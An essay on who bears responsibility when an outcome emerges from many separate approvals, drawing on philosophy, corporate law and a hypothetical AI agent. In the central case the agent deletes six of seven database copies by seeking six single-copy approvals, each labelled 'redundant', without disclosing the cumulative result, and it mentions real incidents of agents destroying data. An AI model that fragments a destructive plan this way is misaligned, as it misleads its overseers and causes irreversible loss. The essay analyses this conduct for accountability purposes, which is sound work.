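# Responsibility for outcomes that no single approval authorized

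## How an outcome can be approved step by step and authorized by nobody

An approval chain is a series of decisions, by one person or several, each of which accepts one change to a plan or a system. Together the changes produce a cumulative outcome, which sometimes nobody in the chain accepted or even heard described. Philosophers, lawyers and organizational researchers have given five main answers to the question of who is responsible if that outcome is harmful: every approver, for a share; the organization; in some cases, nobody; one owner whom the organization named in advance; or whoever the law makes pay, without proof of fault. The question is older than computers, but it has become more pressing because companies now let AI systems carry out long plans while people approve the steps.

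### The seven copies

In an invented case, a company asks an AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out the steps of a task, to cut storage costs. The agent finds seven copies of one customer database. After a fault, the company's repair program compares copies and keeps whatever data most of them share, so it needs at least three. The agent decides to delete six copies and asks six managers to approve one deletion each. In each request, it names a single copy, labels it "redundant" and states the money saved. All six approve, leaving one copy. A fault then occurs, and the company loses the data.

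The label was true of each copy considered alone, since any one of seven copies is redundant. But the agent checked each of the six copies to be deleted against the full set of seven, not against what would remain after the other five deletions. Every manager therefore approved going from seven copies to six, and together the approvals left the company with one copy.

A little arithmetic matters here. Deleting *k* copies leaves 7 − *k*, and the repair works as long as 7 − *k* is at least 3, so four deletions are harmless and five are fatal. The sixth changes nothing. Had any one manager refused, two copies would have remained and the company would still have lost the data; only two refusals could have saved it. An approval is pivotal if the harm would not have happened without it, everything else being equal. None of the six was pivotal. (It is tempting to pick out the fifth manager, whose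 approval took the store from three copies to two. But had the fifth refused, the sixth approval would have done exactly that instead.)

### The problem of many hands

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, the name Thompson used in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), a reprint of that article, says that so many officials contribute to government decisions in so many ways that it is "difficult even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible. Thompson was answering writers who had pictured a lone official gathering the facts, agonizing and deciding. He rejected both placing the responsibility on whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and spreading it over the whole group, because he thought both distort what responsibility means. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996. *Accountability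 in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recounts that she included many hands among four barriers to accountability that computers had raised, along with the habit of dismissing failures as "bugs".

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart later gave a sharper definition, quoted in a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They say the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any of the individuals responsible. This is a stronger claim than Thompson's, since he describes a difficulty that he thinks a careful inquiry would often overcome. Under the sharper definition, the inquiry could establish every fact about the seven copies and still find no manager to hold responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, or a responsibility void.

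The sharper definition also assumes that a collective can be morally responsible. According to the review, the people who wrote it are more interested in avoiding such situations than in what a collective is. But anyone who doubts that a company can be morally responsible will have to describe the seven copies in other terms, and some of the five answers differ on this point.

### What blame requires

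Blame here means moral responsibility for a harm that has already happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, philosophers usually blame a person only if she had enough control over what she did and was aware of what she was doing, including its consequences and moral significance. To blame her for an outcome, they also require that she causally contributed to it, and many require that she did something wrong. In the case of the seven copies, all four conditions are open to question.

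Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, starts from the ordinary test of causation, on which a person is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened but for what she did or failed to do. By this test none of the six managers caused the loss, because each can truthfully say that the company would have lost the data without her approval. Thompson discusses a similar defence, the official's "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". He replies that this excuse depends on pointing to other people, and if it is valid for one person it is valid for each of the others, which leaves nobody to point to.

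He therefore loosens the test. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. This test works for two assassins who each fire a fatal shot, but it fits the managers less well because no single approval was sufficient on its own. To apply it to them, we have to treat the other approvals as a group. If any one approval were removed, each of the remaining five would become necessary.

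van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, arrive at a similar place through a case that they take from the philosopher Björnsson. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour some of a substance into a lake, and two portions are enough to poison it. The structure is that of the seven copies, with one contribution to spare. An influential criterion from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asks, roughly, whether a different movement by this person would have led to a different result, given what the others actually did. For each of the three it would not, so the criterion seems to acquit them all. van de Poel and Sand think this is plainly wrong, because we are inclined to hold all three equally responsible. They suggest asking only for one possible scenario in which the person's choice makes the difference. Every manager satisfies that (let four of the others approve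 and the fifth refuse). But a requirement so easy to meet excludes very few people, and van de Poel and Sand concede that it may be too weak. They do not claim to have found the right test, only that it lies somewhere between the two. Whether one can turn such scenarios into a numerical share of responsibility is a further matter.

Who seems responsible depends partly on how one describes the outcome. In Thompson's example, an oil spill described as environmental harm may have no individual cause on a strict test, but if it is described as a failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well, responsible individuals may be identifiable. Similarly, "the company lost its data" points to no particular manager, but "the approval form gave no running total" may point to whoever designed the form, even though that person approved nothing.

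The managers' best defence is on the knowledge condition, since each saw one request with a label that was true of that copy taken alone. Computers make this kind of ignorance more common because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes, they can obscure the causal connection between a person's actions and their eventual effects. But Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. In his view, an executive can be responsible even if she could not have foreseen the particular blunder, as long as she should have known that blunders of that kind were probable. Whether the managers are excused therefore depends on facts that the example leaves open. A manager should have asked for the count if she knew that the agent was working through the whole store and that recovery needs three copies, but she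 had little reason to ask if she knew neither.

The managers were free in the sense that nobody forced them to approve, but each could have stopped only one deletion, which would not have prevented the loss. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. Regulative control means that the person could have acted otherwise or brought about other consequences, and no manager had it over the loss. Guidance control over an act requires only that the act came from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons, and a manager who read the request and decided on it had that. Fischer and Ravizza hold that blame requires guidance control, not regulative control. For a consequence, they also require the outcome to depend on the act in the right way, which brings back the difficulty about causation.

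Thompson observes that officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the options in front of them, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. He argues that a narrow range of options does not remove responsibility, but that anyone who assigns blame must say which alternatives were really available. The form gave the managers two options, to approve or refuse a single deletion. It did not include "keep three", although a manager could have suggested that by telephone.

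Deleting a spare copy to save money is ordinary housekeeping, and the first four deletions left the database safe. The managers differ in this from the three people at the lake, because pouring a harmful substance into a lake looks wrong whatever anyone else does. Some of our readiness to blame all three may come from that rather than from any view about causes. The managers' most likely fault is failing to ask how many copies would remain, which is a fault only if asking was part of their job. A person's job can even affect whom we single out as a cause. In Thompson's example, an oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the crew on the rig, but we may properly call him one of its most important causes if he neglected his duty.

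None of this clears the managers of blame. Thompson thinks more individuals meet his criteria for responsibility than people expect, provided that we stop accepting the familiar excuses. But he also admits that even after we have blamed everyone who deserves it, the harm may be far larger than the sum of what those individuals did. The company lost its customer records even though the six people who each failed to ask one question committed, at most, six small faults.

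### Blame, liability and the duty to see to it

So far "responsible" has meant "to blame", but the word has other senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of who was at fault when something went wrong from the question of what a person's duties are, as when we say that a parent is responsible for a child. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart distinguish five senses, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking, while obligation and virtue (a readiness to take on duties and use judgment about them) are forward-looking.

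Accountability is a duty to explain, and its conditions are weaker than those for blame. Van de Poel and Sand imagine someone who suddenly slaps the person he is talking to. A reasonable suspicion that he was in control is enough to entitle her to an explanation. If it turns out that he suffers from seizures, he is not to blame, but she was still right to demand the explanation. Each of the six managers might likewise owe the company an explanation of why she approved, and that explanation might then clear her of blame.

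Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it may or may not depend on blame. Philosophers disagree about whether its moral counterpart, an obligation to put things right, depends on blame. As van de Poel and Sand read them, H. L. A. Hart held that a person is morally liable only for what she is to blame for, whereas Tony Honoré held that having caused the harm is sometimes enough. If Honoré is right, the man with seizures ought to call a doctor for the person he has hurt, and a company might owe its customers money for lost data even if its managers did nothing wrong.

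Forward-looking duty is the least familiar of the three, and it may matter most for approval chains. Van de Poel and Sand take their account of it from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who holds that being responsible for something means seeing to it that it comes about. The responsible person checks that some process is in place to bring it about, checks from time to time that the process is still working, and changes it if it is not. She does not have to do the work herself. If she does all this and still fails through bad luck, she has not neglected her duty. In the database example, the duty would be to see to it that at least three copies exist, but nobody had that duty.

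That absence existed before the fault. When the sixth manager approved, the company had lost nothing, so there was no loss to blame anyone for, but someone could already have noticed that nobody was keeping count and assigned the job. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011), which uses climate change as its example, defines the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally problematic. It suggests that whether a given gap is a problem depends on why we distribute responsibility, and so partly on which sense of responsibility we mean. If the purpose is to prevent data loss, the gap to worry about is the missing duty, but if it is to give angry customers someone to blame, the gap is the missing culprit.

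Many people who seem to disagree about who is responsible for the outcome of an approval chain are using "responsible" in different senses. Someone who says that no manager is to blame does not contradict someone who says that the company must pay, or that it should have put one person in charge of the copies. People do disagree when they give different answers to the same question, such as whether a manager who approved one deletion deserves any blame.

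### Approving operations and approving an outcome

Six managers can see six requests and no plan partly because of how people divide up the work of AI systems on long tasks. Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues against giving consequential work to a single opaque agent that both plans and acts. He proposes an "open agency" that separates the roles. People state a goal, and generative models draft a variety of plans for it. Independent evaluators compare the plans and help people choose. Agents with limited tasks, budgets and schedules then carry out the chosen plan in increments, while other independent mechanisms monitor the results and guide revisions. Drexler stresses that one very capable model could fill several or all of these roles. He sees an advantage in having the plan outside the agent, in a form others can read, and considers a poorly explained plan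 a good candidate for rejection.

For the company with seven copies, such an arrangement would have produced several plans, say one that deletes four copies, one that deletes six and one that compresses them all. Dividing the work this way adds workers, but it also gives somebody a chance to review a whole plan, because Drexler applies evaluation and selection to plans and leaves the increments for afterwards. The company worked in increments without that review, and its managers were involved only at the stage of single deletions.

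Huang (2026) describes the same mismatch as one of levels in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, an essay prompted by incidents in which agents destroyed data or deleted mail. Users ask for a task in ordinary language, permissions and confirmations apply to single operations, and the harm occurs at the level of the outcome. Huang writes that an approval record might show 47 green lights and nothing about where they lead. On Huang's reading, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify the level at which that oversight must operate.

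Huang's essay offers an argument rather than measurements, but its underlying point is logical. A manager who approves deleting copy A ordinarily approves deleting it while the other copies remain. Nobody could carry out all six approvals on those terms, because each deletion removes a copy that the other five managers assumed would remain. All six approvals can therefore be valid even though nobody approved the result. To authorize the outcome, someone would have had to approve a different statement, "One copy will remain." Huang mentions software tools that already do roughly this, asking users to approve a desired end state before the system writes any code. For the database, the end state fits in one line, "at least three copies at all times," and checking it before every deletion would have stopped the agent at the fifth.

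The same thing can happen with only one approver. Suppose one manager receives all six requests, one a week, and approves each of them. All the approvals are now hers. Together they certainly caused the loss, and she was free to stop at any point. But she too may never have accepted going from seven copies to one, and whether we blame her will depend almost entirely on whether she should have kept count.

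## The view that each approver answers for a share

If one manager had approved all six deletions, the company would have asked her to explain them. According to the view that each approver answers for a share, the company cannot remove that responsibility by spreading the approvals over six people. Thompson, who has defended the view since 1980, holds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate part of the compensation, so a share in this sense is not a percentage.

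Thompson starts with the flaws in the usual alternatives. The hierarchical model holds whoever is highest in the chain of authority responsible. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on the 1980 article, attributes this model to Max Weber and reports the objection that superiors control their subordinates too imperfectly to be blamed for everything those subordinates do. Thompson also points out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for other responsible people often stops there. If the head of data announced that the loss was her responsibility, the company might never learn why six managers had approved.

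A purely collective answer fails differently, because it makes every member equally blameworthy or excuses them all. Suppose the third manager had approved her deletion but also written to a colleague that somebody should count the copies. Most of us would blame her less than the others, which a purely collective answer doesn't allow.

Thompson also worries that people have less reason to take care if only the organization answers for the result. He criticizes the commission on the September 11, 2001 attacks for deciding not to blame individuals. Its report explained one failure with the words "information was not shared", so a reader who wanted to redesign the agencies could not learn who had failed to share it. Thompson thinks it is enough to hold people responsible for their own specific and substantial mistakes, without blaming anyone for the whole disaster.

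### When the excuses work

Thompson's two criteria are that a person caused the outcome and that she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson treats causation as a yes-or-no test, and how much blame she deserves depends on what she knew and what she could have done instead. All six managers might therefore pass the causal test and still deserve very different amounts of blame, or none.

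The excuse "someone else would have done it" cannot clear everybody. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, it can still work if the fault or its consequences were fairly harmless, or if the person adds that her replacement would have done worse. The example is Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed at his post to keep it from someone who would do more harm. Neither exception covers the managers, because the consequences were not minor and a manager who refused would not have handed her decision to a more reckless colleague.

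For Thompson, whether "I did not know" is a valid excuse depends on whether the ignorance was negligent. The standard of care varies, partly with how much the outcome matters to society and whether blame would deter people. A manager should therefore ask more questions about the only customer database than about duplicate marketing photographs. Thompson also expects officials to anticipate common blunders, so the excuse can weaken over time. A manager who had never heard of an agent destroying data through a series of harmless-looking steps has a better excuse than one who reads about such incidents every month.

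An adviser who says "I only advised" is appealing to the free decision of a second person, which lawyers call a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. According to the student notes, such a decision can relieve the adviser of responsibility, but not automatically, since much depends on how influential the adviser was. Suppose the fifth manager telephones a database engineer, who says from memory that the copy is redundant. The engineer has a fair excuse if the manager can check this herself. If she can't, his answer more or less settles the matter, and he shares the responsibility.

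The managers made decisions, so strictly they cannot claim that they only advised. But an approver in a long chain may believe that her approval is one opinion among several, which somebody else will weigh before anything happens. That belief helps excuse her only if she had good reason to hold it. "It's not my job" is a better excuse for people who were remote from the decision, such as an accountant who later recorded the savings. A manager cannot say it about her own approval, though she may be able to say it about keeping count.

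### Causing a loss without being pivotal

The hardest problem for the view is that none of the six approvals was pivotal. Thompson's modified test of causation could cope with this only if we treated the other approvals as a group. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, have a more general solution. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if her conduct was a suitably autonomous choice and a causal factor in the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They think philosophers who claim to have found gaps "in principle" in individual responsibility have moved too quickly, without doing the formal analysis.

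Braham and van Hees use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for causation. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that occurred and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. In their example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, though any two could have managed. No single walker was needed, but each belongs to two pairs that could have lifted the trunk, and each pair needed both its members. All three therefore helped to cause the rescue.

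The same reasoning works for the database. Any five approvals are enough to make the data unrecoverable after a fault. Six different sets of five can be drawn from the six managers, and each manager belongs to five of them. Take one manager out of a set of five and only four approvals remain fixed. If the other two managers refuse, three copies survive and the repair works. Every approval was therefore a cause of the loss, including the first, which looked entirely safe, and the sixth, which came after the damage was done. (Had the fault occurred before the sixth approval, the sixth manager would not have been a cause, because the data would already have gone.)

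Braham and van Hees hold that a person who causes an outcome is responsible for it only if she also had an opportunity to do otherwise. They measure this opportunity by the "avoidance potential" of each option. They consider the situations that could reasonably be expected to arise from other people's choices, and count those in which a person who took the option would not be a cause of the outcome. She is responsible if she was a cause and had an acceptable option with a higher avoidance potential than the one she took. In their example, two snipers fire at the same victim. The first sniper knows that the second will shoot whatever happens, so he cannot save the victim, but he can avoid being one of the killers.

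Suppose the only situation worth considering is that the other five managers all approve. A manager who also approves is a cause of the loss, so approving has an avoidance potential of 0. One who refuses is not a cause, because the other five approvals are enough without her, so refusing has an avoidance potential of 1. No manager could have saved the database by herself, but each could have avoided being a cause of its loss. This matters in practice because it means the managers cannot all use one another's approvals as an excuse, and if two of them had refused, the company would have kept its data.

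Braham and van Hees add that the alternative must be "eligible", meaning that we could reasonably demand it. A driver who surrenders his car at gunpoint is not responsible for the bank robbery in which the thief uses it. A herder who helps ruin a common pasture is responsible if he could reasonably have grazed fewer cows, but we cannot ask him to keep every cow at home if his family would starve. Keeping one copy takes only a little storage, so refusing to delete it is eligible by almost any standard, provided the manager had some reason to refuse.

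Braham and van Hees test their account on a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that a group can be responsible when no member is. Three employees vote on whether a danger at work is serious, whether a safety device would be effective and whether the pay cut to fund it would be bearable. Each votes no on a different question, so all three propositions pass by two votes to one. Under the rules, the pay cut goes ahead, though every employee thinks it unjustified. Braham and van Hees reply that each employee's votes helped to cause the result. All three are responsible if we could reasonably ask them to vote against their own beliefs to stop the pay cut. Otherwise none is, and Pettit is right about that case.

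So their account allows for gaps in responsibility. It focuses on what each person could reasonably have done, instead of treating the involvement of many people as a general reason that no individual is responsible. The managers could have refused a deletion without misstating their beliefs, so they have less of an excuse than Pettit's employees.

The larger limitation is that Braham and van Hees assume everyone knows which options are open to everyone and which combinations lead to which outcome, and is uncertain only about what the others will choose. They describe this deliberate simplification as a first step, but it removes the managers' best defence, which is that they did not know what their combined approvals would lead to. The result also depends on whom we include in the analysis. A model containing only the six managers and their votes leaves out the person who designed an approval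 form without a running total, so she cannot be responsible in that model.

### Wrong as one of a set

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) proposes that an act which harms no one can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He considers two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter makes anything worse if we consider only the effects of each act, but Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly.

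This needs a limit, or anyone could be added to the set. Parfit defines the people who together do harm as the smallest group such that, had they all acted differently, the harm would not have occurred. For the two shooters, the group is both of them. For the seven copies, it is any two managers, since two refusals would have left three copies. There are fifteen such pairs and no reason to pick one over another. Parfit faces the same problem when five people stand on a platform to raise a lift that needs only four, and he deals with such cases by considering what each person knew or had reason to believe.

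Parfit's best-known example also involves knowledge. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they inflict severe pain. Parfit holds that each torturer acts wrongly if, among other things, he knows what the group's acts do and believes that enough of the others will act. Parfit suspects that we overlook such wrongs because ordinary morality works best in small communities, where serious harm by one person usually left somebody with grounds for complaint.

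Parfit later changed his mind about part of this. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he says that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. He reasons that individuals make the decisions and only individuals deserve blame, so it is enough to ask what each person should have done given what she had reason to believe. Under act consequentialism, the theory he is defending, she should have done whatever had the best expected result.

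To apply this to the fifth manager, suppose she knows that three copies remain and that repair needs three. Her approval makes a difference only if the sixth manager would have refused. Say she puts the chance of that at 1 in 10, the chance of a fault at 1 in 100 and the cost of losing the data at $10 million. Approving then has an expected cost of $10,000. If the deletion saves $500, she should refuse, although the sixth manager will very probably make her refusal pointless. The change of theory therefore leaves her in much the same position. On either version, she is at fault if she had reason to know the danger, and she can still offer ignorance as an excuse.

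In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that a person who knowingly joins a project is accountable for the harm it causes, whatever difference she makes. So many aircraft took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 that no single crewman's contribution mattered much to the firestorm, but Kutz holds each crewman accountable because each intentionally did his part in what the group was doing.

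Kutz therefore doesn't need calculations about sufficient sets, but he does need the person to have a joint project in mind. A manager who thinks she is handling a single housekeeping task has not joined one. If her request is headed "Storage plan, step 5 of 6", she has joined a plan to save money, but it is less clear that this makes her accountable for a loss that nobody in the plan wanted. The further the harm is from the project's purpose, the more the argument seems to depend on whether she could have foreseen it.

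### The first, fifth and sixth managers

How much blame a manager deserves depends on the information in the request she received and on when she decided relative to the other managers. The table assumes the managers decide one after another, the agent carries out each deletion immediately, and nobody asks any questions.

| What the request stated | First manager | Fifth manager | Sixth manager |
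|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, the label "redundant" and the saving | Has an excuse, unless she had reason to ask | The same | The same |
| Also the number of copies before and after | Has an excuse: seven become six | To blame if she knew, or should have known, that repair needs three | To blame mainly for raising no alarm |
| Also the plan to keep one copy, and the minimum of three | To blame | To blame | To blame, again mainly for raising no alarm |

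With the original request, the three managers are in the same position, even though their approvals had very different effects. None knew about the minimum, the other deletions or a joint plan. This makes it harder to justify singling out the fifth manager, since she saw nothing that the first did not.

A running count gives each manager different information. The first reads that the number of copies will fall from seven to six and has no reason to worry. The fifth reads that it will fall from three to two, which is alarming if she knows the minimum but means little otherwise. A company that shows her the count without the minimum has therefore left out information she needs.

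If the sixth manager knows the minimum, she can see that two copies are already too few and that her approval will not make the repair any less possible. Parfit says that someone who brings an extra pint of water to a cart that is already full has no moral reason to pour it in. The sixth manager could likewise argue that she has no reason to withhold her approval. But no fault has occurred yet, and somebody could still make a third copy from the two that remain. By warning the company, she could save the database, which is more than any of the first five could do by refusing alone. She is therefore to blame mostly for her silence, and perhaps more to blame than anybody else if she understood the situation.

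When the request sets out the whole plan, the first manager loses her excuse, because she knows that the plan ends with one copy and that one is not enough. Kutz's principle and Parfit's then apply to her almost as directly as to the fifth manager. She might reply that she relied on the later managers to stop after four deletions. That reply is reasonable if she told them she was relying on them, or if a company rule required them to stop, but otherwise she was only hoping that someone else would refuse.

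### The duty to ask what else

Most real requests probably resemble the first row of the table. One objection is that the view then has no blame to distribute, because each approver acted on the information she had. A defender of the view can reply that she should have looked further. Parfit says people should ask not only whether their own act will harm others, but also whether it belongs to a set of acts that together will. For an approver, this amounts to a duty to ask what else the company has approved and what is still to come.

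This duty is quite plausible in the case of the seven copies. A copy is redundant only if enough others exist, so calling one "redundant" raises the question of how many there are. Deletion is hard to undo, and a phone call to check would have taken a minute. If a manager had reason to ask and did not, her ignorance was her own fault, and she still answers for her share.

But the reply applies less well to the first managers than to the last. If the first manager asks what else the company has approved, the answer is "nothing". The second, third and fourth managers learn that six, five and four copies remain, enough in each case to allow one more deletion. The fifth is the first to get an answer that should stop her. If every manager asked and acted on the answer, the last two would refuse and the database would survive. Fulfilling the duty would therefore prevent the loss, but neglecting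 it would not make all six managers to blame. We could criticize the first four for failing to ask, but they would have learned nothing that mattered by asking about past approvals.

Asking about future approvals would have helped them, because the agent had already decided to delete six copies. But an agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last may have no plan to report. If the manager can ask only the agent, and it repeats that the copy is redundant, she learns nothing new. We could require her to check with a person who knows the system, but that is unreasonable if she has two hundred requests to approve in a day. She cannot be blamed for neglecting a duty that nobody could carry out, and it may be better to ask who gave her so many requests.

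The duty fails most completely when the requests arrive together. Suppose all six managers receive theirs on the same morning, before the agent has deleted anything. Each calls the storage team to ask how many copies exist and what else the company has approved. The team doesn't know about the other requests, so it truthfully tells each manager that seven copies exist and nothing has been approved. All six managers have made a reasonable inquiry, and they all approve their requests.

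## The view that the organization is responsible

Each of the six managers asked, received a true answer and approved, and the company still lost its data. If none of them is to blame, the company is an obvious candidate for blame, since it sent out six separate requests and gave nobody the job of considering the replies together. But anyone who blames the company has to explain how it differs from a crowd leaving a stadium. Such a crowd can crush somebody, and we don't usually think that the crowd, over and above the people in it, did something wrong.

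In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer the best-known explanation of how an organization can be an agent. They define an agent as something that has goals, forms judgments about the world, and acts on those judgments to pursue its goals. An organization is a group agent if its decision procedures let it do this as a unit. A company that judges that demand is rising and builds a factory to profit from it is an agent in this sense, unlike a stadium crowd.

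List and Pettit argue that a company can reach a judgment that nobody in it holds, so "the company judged" is not always shorthand for "most of the people in charge judged".

### Three tests and three reviewers

Suppose a software company releases a new version only if it passes tests for security, heavy traffic and recovery from backup. The results need interpretation, so three reviewers vote on each test and the majority decides.

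| | Security | Traffic | Recovery | Would this reviewer release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Failed | Passed | Passed | No |
| Reviewer B | Passed | Failed | Passed | No |
| Reviewer C | Passed | Passed | Failed | No |
| Majority | Passed, 2 to 1 | Passed, 2 to 1 | Passed, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

Every test passes, so the release goes ahead. Yet each reviewer thinks one test failed and would have refused the release. The company doesn't learn this because it never takes the vote in the last column.

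A different pair of reviewers makes up the majority on each test. B and C judge that the version passes the security test, A and C the traffic test, and A and B the recovery test. No reviewer is in all three pairs, so the company judges that the version passed everything, but no individual reviewer does. Pettit's example of the three employees and their pay cut has the same structure.

Unanimous cases like this are rare, but cases in which most reviewers would refuse need not be. If each of the three reviewers independently marks each test as failed one time in ten, all three would refuse about one in 300 of the versions the company releases, and at least two would refuse about one in ten.

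The company could instead vote directly on the release, and the release would be rejected. But if it also kept the votes on the tests, its records would contain three passed tests and a refusal, which contradicts its own rule. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this difficulty is general. Suppose a voting rule accepts any consistent set of views from each member, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. When questions are connected like these, the rule will sometimes produce contradictory judgments or leave a question unanswered. To be consistent, a group must therefore let some of its judgments differ from what its members think about the matter, and List and Pettit call the judgments the group's own in this sense.

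They also describe a remedy, which is to take a provisional vote on everything, look for contradictions and have the members reconsider. Here the company would need to hold one extra vote.

This doesn't prove that the release was a mistake. If the reviewers are usually right, a two-to-one vote that a test passed is decent evidence that it did. If such a verdict is correct nine times in ten, and errors on different tests are independent, the chance that all three verdicts are correct is 0.9³, or about 73%. Each verdict was reasonable, but someone should have asked whether a 27% chance that at least one test had failed was acceptable for the release.

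### When a group is fit for blame

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit sets three conditions for blaming an agent. The agent must face a choice in which something of value is at stake, be able to judge the options by that value, and have enough control to act on its judgment. Conditions are needed because some agents, such as dogs, cannot be blamed. An agent that wholly lacks the judgment or the control is exempt from blame, and one that partly lacks either has an excuse.

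The software company seems to meet all three conditions. A faulty version could harm its customers, people in the company could meet to discuss that danger and vote on it, and the company could hold the release back. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues more briefly that corporations are "conversable" agents (roughly, agents one can reason with and hold to their word) and that such agents are fit to be held responsible. Customers can ask the company why it released the version, and it can answer in its own name that all three tests passed.

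The account applies less clearly to the case of the seven copies. The software company had a rule for combining votes, which produced a judgment about the release. The storage company had no rule for combining approvals, so it never formed a judgment about keeping one copy. Its fault, if it had one, was failing to form that judgment. It could have done so, because its storage team knew how many copies existed, its engineers knew that repair needed three, and it had six approvals on file.

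Awkwardly, Pettit's conditions give a company a better excuse if it arranges its work so that nobody ever sees a total, because it is then less able to judge totals than a well-run company. One reply is that if the company could have foreseen, when it designed its procedures, that nobody would be counting, its later ignorance was negligent, as a manager's would be. Some philosophers go further and drop the requirement of ability, holding that a group deserves blame if its conduct reflects bad values. A form that lists the money saved but not the copies remaining is some evidence of such values. Many approval procedures accumulate without an overall plan, so the first reply seems safer to me as a general rule only where somebody chose the design.

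### Adding up what employees know

American courts dealt with a similar problem in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough gave one teller at the bank two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank recorded each check separately and filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena. McDonough and the two former head tellers charged with the bank were not convicted, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. The First Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the verdict.

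One difficulty for the prosecution was that an employee who knew about the withdrawals might not know of the duty to report them, while other employees did. The trial judge told the jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew, which lawyers call the collective knowledge doctrine. According to LexPlug's brief for students on the appeal, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, a company can willfully break such a duty through its employees' collective knowledge or through flagrant indifference to its obligations.

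By the same reasoning, the storage company knew that it had seven copies, that it needed three and that it had approved six deletions. But nobody had put those facts together, and it is possible to know an argument's premises without knowing its conclusion. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected collective knowledge as proof of fault in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, a civil case about false claims for government money. The court objected to combining pieces of innocent knowledge to establish a guilty state of mind.

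The bank case also depended on how the regulations defined a transaction. The First Circuit held that the amount of cash handed over mattered, not the number of checks, so each visit was one reportable transfer. Two years earlier, it had considered a customer named Anzalone, who bought nine checks on nine separate days for a total of $75,000. It found that his bank had committed no crime because the bank did not know he was splitting up his money to avoid a report. An approval chain that runs for weeks looks more like Anzalone's nine days than McDonough's single visits. The Treasury later amended its rules to require banks to add up a customer's transactions within one day, which gave them a duty to know the total.

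### One guilty manager

British prosecutors usually start from a guilty individual and then show that this person's guilt counts as the company's. Under the older "identification" doctrine, which still exists, the individual must be the company's "directing mind and will". The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, guidance it shares with the Serious Fraud Office, says even a director does not automatically qualify. In a 2018 case against Barclays, the judge required that the individual have full discretion to act independently of the board in the matter concerned. Stocker (2026), in *Senior manager offences expose companies to wider criminal liability*, says the doctrine made large organizations notoriously hard to hold to account.

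Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes in 2023. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since June 29, 2026, extends the relaxed test to every offence. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organization commits it too. Senior managers are people with a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in deciding how others manage them. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), whether someone is a senior manager depends on their real influence on decisions, whatever their job title, and a company can be liable even when it is the victim of the offence. Hargreaves's *Section 250* (2026) adds that good compliance procedures are no defence.

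The rule is broad, but it is of little use for approval chains in which nobody commits an offence. Clyde & Co's *One way or another* (2026) calls the provision "parasitic" because the company's liability depends on an offence by the senior manager. Even if all six storage managers were senior, section 250 would not combine their innocent approvals into an offence.

Failure-to-prevent offences put more weight on how a company organizes itself. They cover bribery, helping others to evade tax and, for large organizations since September 2025, fraud. If an employee, agent or other "associated person" commits the underlying crime in the circumstances the statute describes, the company is liable whether or not its leaders knew. It has a defence if its prevention procedures were reasonable, or "adequate" for bribery. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that a lack of records showing such procedures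 may itself be evidence.

These offences still require that somebody committed the underlying crime. Corporate manslaughter is closer to the view that the organization is responsible, because the jury considers whether the way the organization managed its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but no individual manager has to be guilty. A comparable offence for data loss would let a court ask directly why the storage company had no running total.

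### Groups that include AI agents

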